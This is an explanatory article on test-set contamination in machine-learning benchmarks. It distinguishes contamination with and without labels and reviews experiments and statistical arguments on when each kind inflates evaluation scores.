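# Test-set contamination with and without labels: when each inflates evaluation scores

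## Test inputs, labels and what an inflated score means

Machine-learning researchers evaluate a model by giving it new questions and counting how many it answers correctly. The questions and their answers make up a test set, and a public test set that many groups use to compare models is called a benchmark. The count is informative only if the model has not already trained on the questions. Models trained on large parts of the web often have, and this overlap between test items and training data is called test-set contamination. The training data may contain a question without its answer. Researchers agree that training on both spoils a test, but they disagree about whether training on the questions alone does.

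SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, asks a model to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. One test sentence begins "lathan and diggs have considerable personal charm" and goes on to praise the pair's rapport on screen. The sentence is the input, the only part the model receives. The label is the correct answer, here surely "positive", which SST-2 writes as 1. The public test file does not contain this label. A user of the dataset, abdullahalzubaer, pointed out in *Confusion regarding the label of the test dataset* that every test sentence is marked −1 instead of the 0 or 1 given in the dataset's description. An edit by mariosasko, *Explain the value of the test set labels*, added that the organisers hide the test labels. The training file does include labels. For example, it marks "contains no wit , only labored gags" as 0, for negative. The dataset's page on Hugging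 Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 67,349 training items and 1,821 test items.

Text like this can reach a language model at different stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. This takes no labels, since the text itself supplies the words to be predicted. RoBERTa, the starting model in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), learned by filling in randomly masked words in over 160 gigabytes of English text. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers show the pretrained model labelled examples of one task, such as the SST-2 training file, and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. Zero-shot prompting skips that step. The user writes an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), adds the sentence, and takes whatever the model produces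 next as its answer. In few-shot work, the model gets a small number of labelled examples, either in the prompt or through brief fine-tuning.

### Contamination with and without labels

The distinction between the two kinds of exposure goes back to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), in which Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched for benchmark items in C4, a pretraining corpus of about 156 billion words filtered from an April 2019 web crawl. They called contamination "input-and-label" when the corpus also contains the answers, and "input" when it does not. They wrote that a test set is unfit for evaluating the model if its labels are in the corpus. They considered unlabelled text from a benchmark's training set generally no problem for classification, but warned that it could mislead in few-shot and zero-shot tests. Li's *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) repeats the distinction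 and the caution.

Two categories are enough for sentiment labels. They fit less well when the answer is itself a piece of text, as in translation or summarisation, because such an answer can turn up in a corpus by itself. Dodge and colleagues searched for reference summaries without checking for the articles they summarise, and filed the matches under input-and-label contamination, reasoning that a model could copy a text it had seen. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, drew finer lines for machine translation. They trained models on the source sentence only, on the target sentence only, on the two together, and on the two as separate, unconnected samples. That gives four cases:

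| Kind of contamination | What the training data contain | Example, for German to English | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | The input together with its label | "Der Film ist gut" followed by "The film is good" | Input-and-label, ground-truth, full |
| Unlabelled | The input without its label | "Der Film ist gut" | Input-only, text-only, source-only |
| Answer-only | The label without the input | "The film is good" | Target-only |
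| Unpaired | Both, in separate places, with nothing to match them | The German sentence in one document, the English in another | |

Terms vary between papers. For instance, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment whose two conditions were called "text-only" and "ground-truth". For a task like SST-2, answer-only contamination has little meaning, since every English corpus contains the word "positive". Unpaired contamination does make sense there, for example when one file contains the test sentences and another contains their labels as 0s and 1s in a different order.

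Test inputs can enter training data without their labels even when nobody is careless. Benchmark organisers commonly publish test inputs and withhold the labels, because entrants can then submit predictions instead of code (Dubey 2024, *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*). SST-2's test file, for example, contains 1,821 sentences, each with −1 in place of its label. The inputs may also have been on the web before the benchmark existed. The passages in the reading tests SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ come from Wikipedia, so a crawler that copies Wikipedia collects them without the tests' questions and answers. Dodge and colleagues found 200 of the SST-2 test sentences in C4. Some developers deliberately train on test-like inputs. Dubey's example is Gemma 2, a Google model whose pretraining included prompts from the chatbot benchmark LMSYS.

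Labels can also end up on the web when someone uploads a complete dataset to a code-sharing site. A contaminated corpus may well therefore contain a benchmark's inputs in many places but its labels in only a few, or none.

### Two meanings of "inflated"

People call a benchmark score inflated when it makes a model look better at something than it is. That "something" can mean two different things, and a score can be inflated as a measure of one but sound as a measure of the other.

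Take a test set of 1,000 film-review sentences and a model that classifies 85% of such sentences correctly when they are new to it. Suppose it has memorised the labels of 400 of the test items. It gets all 400 right, plus 85% of the other 600, which is 510. Its score is 91%. Now draw another 1,000 sentences from the same reviewers by the same procedure, a fresh sample, and the same model will score about 85%. The difference of six points is optimistic bias:

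optimistic bias = expected score on the test set − expected score on a fresh sample

"Expected" here means averaged over which sentences happened to land in the test set and over the random elements of training. On a test of SST-2's size, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score about 0.7 points above or below that by chance. Scores on two such tests will typically differ by about one point, so a single small gap is weak evidence of bias.

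The other kind of inflation remains however many fresh samples are drawn from the same source. Suppose a model scores 91% on the test set and 91% on new sentences from the same film reviewers, but 78% on complaints to a bank. The test score has no optimistic bias for the reviewers' sentences, but anyone who takes it as a measure of general ability to recognise sentiment will overestimate the model's accuracy on the bank complaints by 13 points. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) had this sort of overstatement in mind when they complained in *RAFT* that researchers choose benchmark tasks to test language models, and that such tasks may lack difficulties found in real use, such as long documents.

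Results from Gururangan and colleagues show a mild case. They pretrained RoBERTa further on the unlabelled text of RCT, a task about the roles of sentences in medical abstracts. This raised the score after fine-tuning from 88.1 to 88.3 on held-out RCT items. When they fine-tuned the same adapted model for ChemProt, another biomedical task, about relations between chemicals and proteins, it scored 81.1, compared with 83.2 for plain RoBERTa. The ChemProt scores varied by around a point between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but no one could have predicted the drop from the RCT score.

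Some definitions of contamination conflate the two meanings. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts a model as contaminated at the "domain level" if its training data come from roughly the same distribution as the test set, for example from another random split of the same benchmark. By that standard, any model fine-tuned on SST-2's training file is contaminated, even if its test score exactly predicts its score on a fresh sample. The definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know about ability beyond the benchmark, but it doesn't help determine whether training on the test inputs had an effect that training on similar inputs would not have had.

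And that is the difficulty with unlabelled contamination. Training on text that resembles the test can make a model better at all text of that kind, an improvement that goes by the name of adaptation gain here. Here are three invented models, the last two of which trained on the unlabelled test inputs:

| | Test set | Fresh sample | Adaptation gain | Optimistic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control (no test inputs in training) | 85% | 85% | – | 0 |
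| Model A | 88% | 88% | 3 points | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 86% | 1 point | 2 points |

Model A has learned something about film reviews, while Model B has learned a little about film reviews and something about these particular 1,000 sentences. Both score three points higher than the clean control, so that comparison can't distinguish them. From here on, an inflated score means one with optimistic bias, like Model B's. A score that is right for its benchmark but misleading about wider ability is a separate problem.

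### The RAFT policy and the IMDB objection

Researchers disagree about the use of unlabelled test inputs. RAFT, a benchmark from Alex and colleagues, consists of 11 text-classification tasks of the sort people give to research assistants, such as sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples and between 150 and 5,000 test inputs. The organisers withhold the test labels, and entrants upload their predictions. The rules allow entrants to use the test inputs, and Alex and colleagues wrote, "We encourage unsupervised pre-training on the unlabelled examples". They reasoned that people who face such a task in practice usually have the unlabelled data already.

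This view has some merit. One RAFT task asks which papers should pass the first screening for a review of research on charitable giving, and its test set contains 2,243 papers. A researcher who had to screen them might label 50, adapt a model to the whole set and use it to classify the rest. The researcher needs the model to be accurate only on these papers, so it doesn't matter if that accuracy is an optimistically biased estimate of how well the model would do on new ones.

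People also consult a leaderboard to choose a method for their own text, and then they care about how well it does on a fresh sample. Dubey, who reads the RAFT policy as an implicit assumption that pretraining on test inputs does not inflate scores, also worries about fairness between methods. Some few-shot methods can easily use unlabelled text, while users of others, including prompting, commonly work from labelled text only. If test text gives an unearned advantage, the ranking will favour the methods that can use it. RAFT's test labels were a concern too, because those for nine of its 11 tasks were already public elsewhere. Alex and colleagues could only discourage entrants from looking for them.

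Gururangan and colleagues took the stricter view, in a single sentence of an appendix. They named XLNet, a large language model, as the state of the art on IMDB, a benchmark of 100,000 film reviews, with 25,000 labelled for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 unlabelled. XLNet scored 96.2. They acknowledged that Thongtan and Phienthrakul had reported 97.42 in 2019, "but they train their word vectors on the test set". Their own paper recommends extra pretraining on a task's unlabelled training text, which raised RoBERTa's IMDB score from 95.0 to 95.5, so they objected only to using text from the test set. They did not measure the harm. Dubey contrasts this objection with RAFT's policy and with a well-known statistics textbook, which holds that screening data without the labels gives no unfair advantage.

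The complaint was factually correct. Thongtan and Phienthrakul, in *Sentiment Classification using Document Embeddings trained with Cosine Similarity*, represented each review as a vector of 500 numbers, which they trained to predict the words and short phrases in that review. They learned the vectors from all 100,000 reviews, including the test reviews, and then fitted a simple classifier to the labelled training reviews. Le and Mikolov, who introduced this type of vector in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014), had learned theirs from only the 75,000 reviews outside the test set.

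But the 97.42 was wrong for a different reason. Zhang and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, found a bug in the code. The record-setting system joined each review's vector to a second description of the review, based on weighted word and phrase counts. The two descriptions came from files that listed the reviews in different orders, but both files kept positive and negative reviews in separate blocks. The program therefore joined the vector of one test review to the word counts of another with the same label, which nobody could do without knowing the labels. This made the test easier. A classifier using either description alone got fewer than 10% of the reviews wrong, so a hard review was usually combined with an easy one from the same class, which helped the classifier choose the right label.

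With the descriptions correctly matched, accuracy fell to 93.68%. As a check, Zhang and Arefyev deliberately scrambled the pairing in both the training and test reviews. Scrambling within each class gave 97.43% on average, almost exactly the old record, and scrambling across classes gave 91.64%. Thongtan and Phienthrakul have since corrected their paper.

Test labels added 3.74 points to the score that drew the objection to using unlabelled test text. How much the test text itself added is still unknown, because the vectors used for the corrected score were also trained on the test reviews.

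## How labels seen in training raise a score

In the IMDB case, a bug let the test labels affect the score. A language model can also learn test labels from its training text if they appear there beside their inputs. For example, a web page might list the SST-2 test sentences with their answers, so that the line praising Lathan and Diggs ends with a 1.

A GPT-type model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in the training text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The line about Lathan and Diggs ends with the token "1", so training on it makes "1" more probable after that sentence, and each further copy of the line has the same effect. Later, a tester puts the sentence in a prompt and asks for the label. If the prompt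 is close enough to the training text, the model gives "1" a high probability and gets the item right, whether or not it can recognise a favourable review.

Any of these steps can fail. A single adjustment is small, and training on other text can undo it. The prompt may also be too different from the training text, as it was in one experiment in *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They pretrained pairs of models on the same English text, but added labelled test items for one model in each pair. Some items came from WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two candidates fits a gap in a sentence. When they inserted an item as a multiple-choice question but tested it as gap-filling, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Recall also doesn't raise the score on an item that the model would have got right anyway.

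### How much recall adds

A simple formula splits a contaminated score into two parts:

observed accuracy = f · p_recall + (1 − f) · p_general

Here f is the share of test items that appeared in training with their labels, p_recall is the model's accuracy on those items, and p_general is its accuracy on the rest. The earlier example of 1,000 film-review sentences had f = 0.4, p_recall = 1 and p_general = 0.85, which gives 0.4 + 0.51 = 0.91. If the contaminated items are typical of the test, the model will score p_general on a fresh sample, so

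optimistic bias = f · (p_recall − p_general)

In the example, perfect recall adds 0.4 × 0.15, or six points, to the score. For a weaker model with p_general = 0.5, it adds 20 points. If the stronger model's recall is incomplete and it gets only 90% of the contaminated items right, it gains only two points.

Contaminated items may not be typical, though, and then p_general in the second formula has to be the accuracy the model would have had on those items without contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of item difficulty in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They used the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models to simulate tests of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with 30% of the questions contaminated. When the contaminated questions were chosen at random, the score was off by 1.8 points if each had appeared once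 in training, 6.4 points at 16 copies and 13.1 points at 64 or 256 copies. When the heavily copied questions were hard for the clean control, the error was 29.2 points, compared with 0.5 points when they were easy. Contaminating 30% of a test can add at most 30 points, so with the hard questions, recall must have turned nearly all of the contaminated answers from wrong to right.

### Memorising a label and using it

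In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first controlled measurement of the effect. They used BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and mainly SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five labels. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, each followed by its label, as in "I love it! 1", and held out another 1,000 test sentences. Then they fine-tuned the model on the training sentences and compared its accuracy on the seen and unseen test sentences. They had split the test sentences at random, so the unseen ones serve as a fresh sample, and the difference in accuracy is p_recall − p_general.

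Magar and Schwartz (2022) compared BERT's performance on test examples it had seen with their labels in pretraining and on examples it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, they masked the label after each test sentence and checked whether BERT filled in the right one. They called the gap between seen and unseen examples on this check memorisation. After fine-tuning, they measured the same gap on the task itself and called it exploitation. Contamination inflates a fine-tuned model's benchmark score only by the amount of exploitation.

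When BERT trained on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the SST-5 sentences, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. At around 20 words per sentence, the copies made up roughly a tenth of the training data. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 copies, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was below one point. So BERT could fill in labels it had seen and still get almost no benefit on the task.

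Fine-tuning may be part of the reason. It normally replaces BERT's word-predicting layer with a new classifier, which learns from the training sentences and does not have to use a stored link between a test sentence and the token "1". The random seed also matters. When Magar and Schwartz repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds, two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were among the three worst on unseen sentences.

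BERT has few opportunities to learn a label during pretraining because it predicts only masked tokens, which are about 15% of the total. In 100 copies of a labelled sentence, it has to predict the label only about 15 times. When Magar and Schwartz masked the label more often, both memorisation and exploitation rose. A GPT-type model predicts every token in turn, so the same number of copies could have a larger effect. Magar and Schwartz did not study unlabelled contamination.

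### Copies, model size and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained GPT-type models from scratch and tested them without fine-tuning. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks and kept 10,000 out of training. They added other groups of questions to the training data with the correct answers, repeating each group a set number of times. The models in this table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

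| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and more than 15 for the largest, even though the largest trained on far more other text.

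Additional fresh text weakens the effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. To find out why, they placed all the copies early in a training run and then continued on new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete.

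OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, showed similar forgetting. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates the forgetting result, but a statistically significant gap remained at 144 copies. The suspected cause is a systematic difference between the groups of questions.

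Timing had the same influence in the Hubble models. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted test items only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not memorised them. Items inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than items spread over the whole run. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting test items just once was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

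Magar and Schwartz had found the opposite. In their experiments, contamination in the first third of pretraining led to as much as 17 points of exploitation, and contamination at the end led to none. Their runs were so short that little fresh text followed the early copies. They also lowered the learning rate during training, which shrank each adjustment, so late copies changed the model less. When they kept the rate constant, late copies had more effect. The later experiments are probably a better guide to large pretraining runs.

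Two studies found opposite effects of fine-tuning. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), which covers programming tasks, found that large-scale fine-tuning removed the effect of matched inputs and labels in GPT-2, while little or no fine-tuning left it visible. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that further pretraining on clean data shrank the contaminated models' lead over clean controls, but fine-tuning on the task restored it. A contaminated model that scores no better than a clean one may therefore still have some memory of the labels.

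### When the answer is a worked solution

A sentiment label is a single token, but many newer benchmarks require a long answer. Suppose a model has memorised a solution well enough to produce each token correctly with probability 0.99 if all earlier tokens are correct. It will reproduce a 100-token solution with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 400-token solution with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. A model must therefore memorise a long answer much more firmly than a label to reproduce it as reliably.

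In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this with MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems in its test set. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems and their solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling.

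Memorisation began much earlier than that. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured test loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to the losses of clean models of different sizes to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach. Almost all the contaminated models, including most of those with just one copy, had losses below that estimate. Such a model gives the right solution a much higher probability than a clean model would, but still can't write it out. Magar and Schwartz's gap between memorisation and exploitation therefore also appears without fine-tuning.

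The high scores did not come from mathematical ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, accuracy never exceeded 0.04%, even for models that had trained on 316 copies. Models this small can hardly solve competition problems, so p_general was close to zero and almost the entire score was optimistic bias. A larger model with some real ability might respond differently to the same data.

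They then fine-tuned the models on the separate MATH training set. This lowered the test loss for models with fewer than 10 copies of the test set in pretraining, had no effect at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10. They also measured the loss on the problems with changed numbers, which were new to every model, and fine-tuning improved it in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models thus got better at new problems of this kind, but they also forgot the test solutions, which raised their test loss enough to make fine-tuning look harmful.

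The effect of contamination also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one, and one wrong token can be enough to stop it from reproducing a memorised solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

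### Deliberate contamination in Gaperon

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) deliberately contaminated their own French-English models to measure how much this would raise the models' scores. They made two versions of each model, "Garlic" and "Pepper". The last part of Garlic's training included benchmark test sets with their answers. Pepper trained on similar data without the test sets, so it can serve as a rough clean control.

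On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap between the Garlic and Pepper versions grew with model size. Garlic scored 39.1% against Pepper's 38.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 59.2% against 54.9% at 8 billion, and 70.9% against 55.9% at 24 billion. This fits the finding that larger models memorise more readily, although the three sizes also differed in how much text they had trained on.

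The gains were still smaller than one might expect from training on the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a strong model of similar size, only when test data made up 16% of its final training mix. At the higher ratios, the model went through the test data several hundred times without reaching perfect accuracy. Godey and colleagues suggest that the rest of the mix kept it from memorising everything. Above a ratio of 75% it memorised the test data, but then a slight difference in format between the training text and the prompt led to extremely low scores.

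Scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of the mix. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, Pepper scored 39.4% and the Garlic model with 16% test data scored 56.3%. Scores on two other left-out benchmarks hardly changed at that ratio. The models must therefore have learned something from the test sets that helped on new questions, so the difference between Garlic and Pepper on a contaminated benchmark may include some adaptation gain as well as optimistic bias.

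### Reworded test items

Besides exact copies of test problems, training text may contain the same problems in different words, together with answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such an item a semantic duplicate, meaning that someone who learns to solve it can also solve the test item. For example, if a test problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, another program in the training data that does this is a semantic duplicate. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination, and it is common. They found semantic duplicates of every test problem in MBPP, a Python programming benchmark, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3.

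They divided each of three benchmarks into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 either on exact copies or on reworded versions of one half. The training answers were step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original wording of both halves:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Reworded: seen / unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
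| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |

The reworded MuSR items here come from one of three rewriting methods, which gave similar results. The ZebraLogic figures are for simple paraphrases. A more drastic rewriting lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. Olmo 3's earlier training had included about half of the test set, so the ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret.

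The gap between the halves is an estimate of optimistic bias on the seen items. It is 14 points for exact copies of MBPP, and close to zero for reworded MBPP items and for both kinds of MuSR training. Accuracy on MuSR rose by more than 20 points, but it rose just as much on items that Olmo 3 had not trained on in any form, so this is an adaptation gain by the definitions used here. Spiesberger and colleagues still regard it as a problem. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which they take to mean that the model had improved at MuSR rather than at reasoning in general. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak, because Olmo 3 did little better than chance on the detective puzzles throughout. The solutions from the stronger model may also have contributed, since a better teacher led to larger gains.

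They also tested a level of contamination closer to what they had found in real training data, with four reworded versions of each seen MuSR item among 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points above clean controls on the seen half and 10 to 11 points above them on the unseen half. Most of the gain again carried over to unseen items, and the gains on the two halves differed by roughly 3 to 6 points.

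These conditions still favour memorisation. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) lists three reasons why a model memorises copies planted in continued training more easily than copies in ordinary pretraining: they make up a far larger share of the data, the model sees them more often, and no later training can overwrite them. All three apply to the MuSR experiment, where the reworded items made up 5% of the examples because the duplicates of every seen item were included at once.

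Pretraining on reworded test questions does not always raise the score on the originals. Wei, Godbole and colleagues pretrained models on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers, and the models failed to answer the original questions. When they did the same with short biographies, however, the models could recall facts about the people in response to new prompts. They suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few for a model to learn the task, so it only memorises them.

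## Why inputs without labels seem harmless, and where that argument fails

A model that has trained on a test sentence without its label has no stored answer to recall, so many statisticians have concluded that this kind of exposure is safe. Their view predates today's language models, and its best-known statement is a short passage in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman.

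### The textbook claim

Cross-validation is a way of testing a model when data are scarce. An analyst splits the data into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Any step that uses the labels has to come after the split. The textbook illustrates why with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to the class. No classifier can do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. But if the analyst picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples before cross-validating, the measured error rate is 3%.

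Hastie and his co-authors then make an exception for screening that ignores the labels. The analyst may do this before the split, for example by keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most across all 50 samples. They write that this "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". Dubey, who tested the idea on language models, points out that they offer no reference or evidence for the claim.

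Scientists often preprocess a whole dataset before splitting it. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) examined 20 papers with cross-validated models published in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018. In seven of them, the researchers seemed to have processed all the data before the split, for example by rescaling measurements or filtering categories by how often they occurred. The user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used software package, recommends rescaling all the data first.

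Pretraining on unlabelled test inputs is a larger operation, but it also ignores the labels. If the textbook exception holds for every method that does so, it covers such pretraining too.

### The argument from conditional independence

The textbook gives only a one-sentence reason for this claim, but there is a stronger argument. Let D be the training data, and let x₁, …, xₘ be the test inputs, with labels y₁, …, yₘ. If the test items are independent of each other and of D, then once we know an input xᵢ, D and the other test inputs give no further information about its label yᵢ.

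Now let a developer build a model f from D and the test inputs, by any method at all, with or without random choices along the way. The test labels play no part in this. So even after we learn exactly which model came out, each label yᵢ still has the same probabilities as before, which depend only on xᵢ. The chance that the model gets item i right is therefore P(y = f(xᵢ) | xᵢ), the chance that a newly drawn label for that input would match the model's answer. Averaging over the items gives

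expected score, given f and the test inputs = (1/m) · Σ P(y = f(xᵢ) | xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the model's accuracy on those m inputs, so the score is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, however long the model trained on the inputs. The proof fails for labelled contamination. If the model has stored the labels, knowing the trained model gives us information about them, which changes their probabilities.

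Suppose someone labels 1,000 test sentences "positive" or "negative" by tossing a fair coin for each. A model can train on the sentences alone a thousand times and learn nothing about the tosses. Its expected score is 50%, and chance will typically move the actual score by about 1.6 points. A model that has trained on the sentences with their labels can score 100%, although its expected score on new sentences with new tosses is still 50%. Contamination can therefore inflate the expected score by 50 points even when there is no pattern to learn, but only if it includes the labels.

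The developer must also not use the test labels indirectly, for example by choosing between models based on their test scores. If 20 models guess the coin flips independently, the best will score about 53% on average, even though none was trained on a label. The IMDB record described earlier involved a less obvious leak, because the order of the reviews in two files depended on their labels.

### Accuracy on seen inputs and on new ones

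The proof covers only inputs the model has already seen. It doesn't show whether the model is equally accurate on inputs from a fresh sample, and optimistic bias depends on that.

This gap can't appear with coin-flip labels, because every model is right half the time on every sentence, seen or unseen. With real sentiment labels, accuracy can differ between seen and unseen sentences. A model that has trained on the line about Lathan and Diggs, even without its label, might have learned that these are the names of two actors, and so be more likely to classify that sentence correctly than a similar one about actors it has never come across. The proof does not rule out the invented Model B, with its two points of optimistic bias.

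For many benchmarks, the proof establishes even less than it seems to. Suppose every test sentence has one undisputed label. Collecting labels for the same 1,000 sentences again would produce the same labels, so the score equals the model's accuracy on those sentences by definition. This holds even for a model that has memorised all the labels, so only a comparison with new inputs can show whether the score is inflated.

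*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) examines a related gap in regression, where the label is a number. For a model trained on labelled data, it compares the error on the training inputs with newly drawn labels to the error on new inputs. In ordinary least-squares regression, the error on new inputs is never smaller on average. For example, in a correct linear model with ten normally distributed features and 50 training items, uncertainty in the fitted coefficients adds 20% of the noise variance to the error on the training inputs and about 26% to the error on new ones.

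Error is not always higher on new inputs than on old ones. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that when this penalty is heavy, predictions vary less on new inputs than on old ones, and the overall error on new inputs can be smaller too. The prediction for an old input is pulled towards its noisy training label, and a newly drawn label for the same input will not repeat that noise.

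*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) considers a more extreme case, a model that fits every training label exactly and yet approaches the lowest possible error on new inputs as the data grow. If the labels have noise variance σ², that lowest error is σ². On a training input, the model repeats the old noisy label. A new label for the same input has its own independent noise, so the model's error there is 2σ², twice the error it approaches on new inputs.

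These models had a label for each old input, so they do not show how inputs alone affect evaluation scores. Moscovich and Rosset studied that question directly.

### How Moscovich and Rosset measure the bias

They consider n labelled training items and m test items. An analyst first uses all n + m inputs, without any labels, to choose a transformation of the data, then trains a model on the transformed training items, and finally measures its error on the transformed test items. The bias is

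bias = expected error on the test items − expected error of the same model on new items

Because this is a difference in errors, a negative value means optimistic bias, where the test makes the model look too good. Moscovich and Rosset compare a model with itself, so an adaptation gain doesn't count as bias. The one earlier study they knew of, on gene microarrays, compared two models built in different ways. Moscovich and Rosset's results also apply to cross-validation, since the expected bias is the same for each split.

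If the analyst chooses the transformation without looking at the data, the bias is zero. Otherwise, even a very mild transformation affects seen and new inputs differently. Suppose the analyst subtracts the average of 20 numbers from each of them. Each number pulls the average slightly towards itself, so after the subtraction its expected square is 0.95 times the original variance. A new number has no influence on the average, so its expected square after the same subtraction is 1.05 times the variance.

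Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing the transformation from the training inputs only and then applying it unchanged to the test inputs.

### Rare categories

In one of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, this small difference has a large effect on the score. Each input is one of C equally common categories, and each category has its own average label, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For instance, the category could be a film's director, and the label could be how far the film's rating lies above or below the norm. A category's average is hard to estimate from few examples, so analysts often merge all such categories into a single "rare" group. The model predicts 0 for the rare group and, for any other category, the average of that category's training labels.

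In the simplest case, the labels have no noise, there is a single test item (as in leave-one-out cross-validation), and a category counts as rare if it occurs fewer than twice in the training and test inputs together. The prediction is then exactly right if the test item's category is not rare, and has an expected squared error of 1 if it is.

The test item always contributes one occurrence of its own category. Its category is therefore rare only if none of the n training items belongs to it, which has probability

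(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

A new item contributes nothing to the count. The model also gets it wrong if its category occurs exactly once in the training data and the test item belongs to some other category. That has probability

(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

and since this is the only situation in which the two items fare differently, it is also the size of the bias:

bias = −(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

With 20 training items and 20 categories, the expected error on the test item is 0.36, half the true error of 0.72 on new items, even though the analyst never used the test label.

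The same reasoning gives the error of a clean control, for which the analyst counts only the training items when deciding what is rare:

| Inputs used to decide which categories are rare | Error on the test item | Error on a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs only (clean control) | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Training inputs and the test input | 0.358 | 0.717 |

Including the test input lowers the measured error by 0.378. Only 0.019 of this is an adaptation gain, which occurs because one more input makes slightly fewer categories rare. The remaining 0.358 is optimistic bias.

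The test also hides that merging rare categories was a bad idea here. Without noise, one training label is enough for a perfect prediction, so a model that never merged anything would have an error of 0.358 on new items. The analyst measures the same 0.358 for the model with merging and has no reason to suspect that its true error is twice as large.

As training data increase, the bias rises and then falls. With 20 categories, the measured error is too low by 0.19 for five training items, 0.36 for 20, 0.26 for 40 and 0.03 for 100. The bias is smaller with five items than with 20 because most test items then belong to categories that have no training label, so it makes no difference whether they are called rare. It is close to zero with 100 items because hardly any categories are rare.

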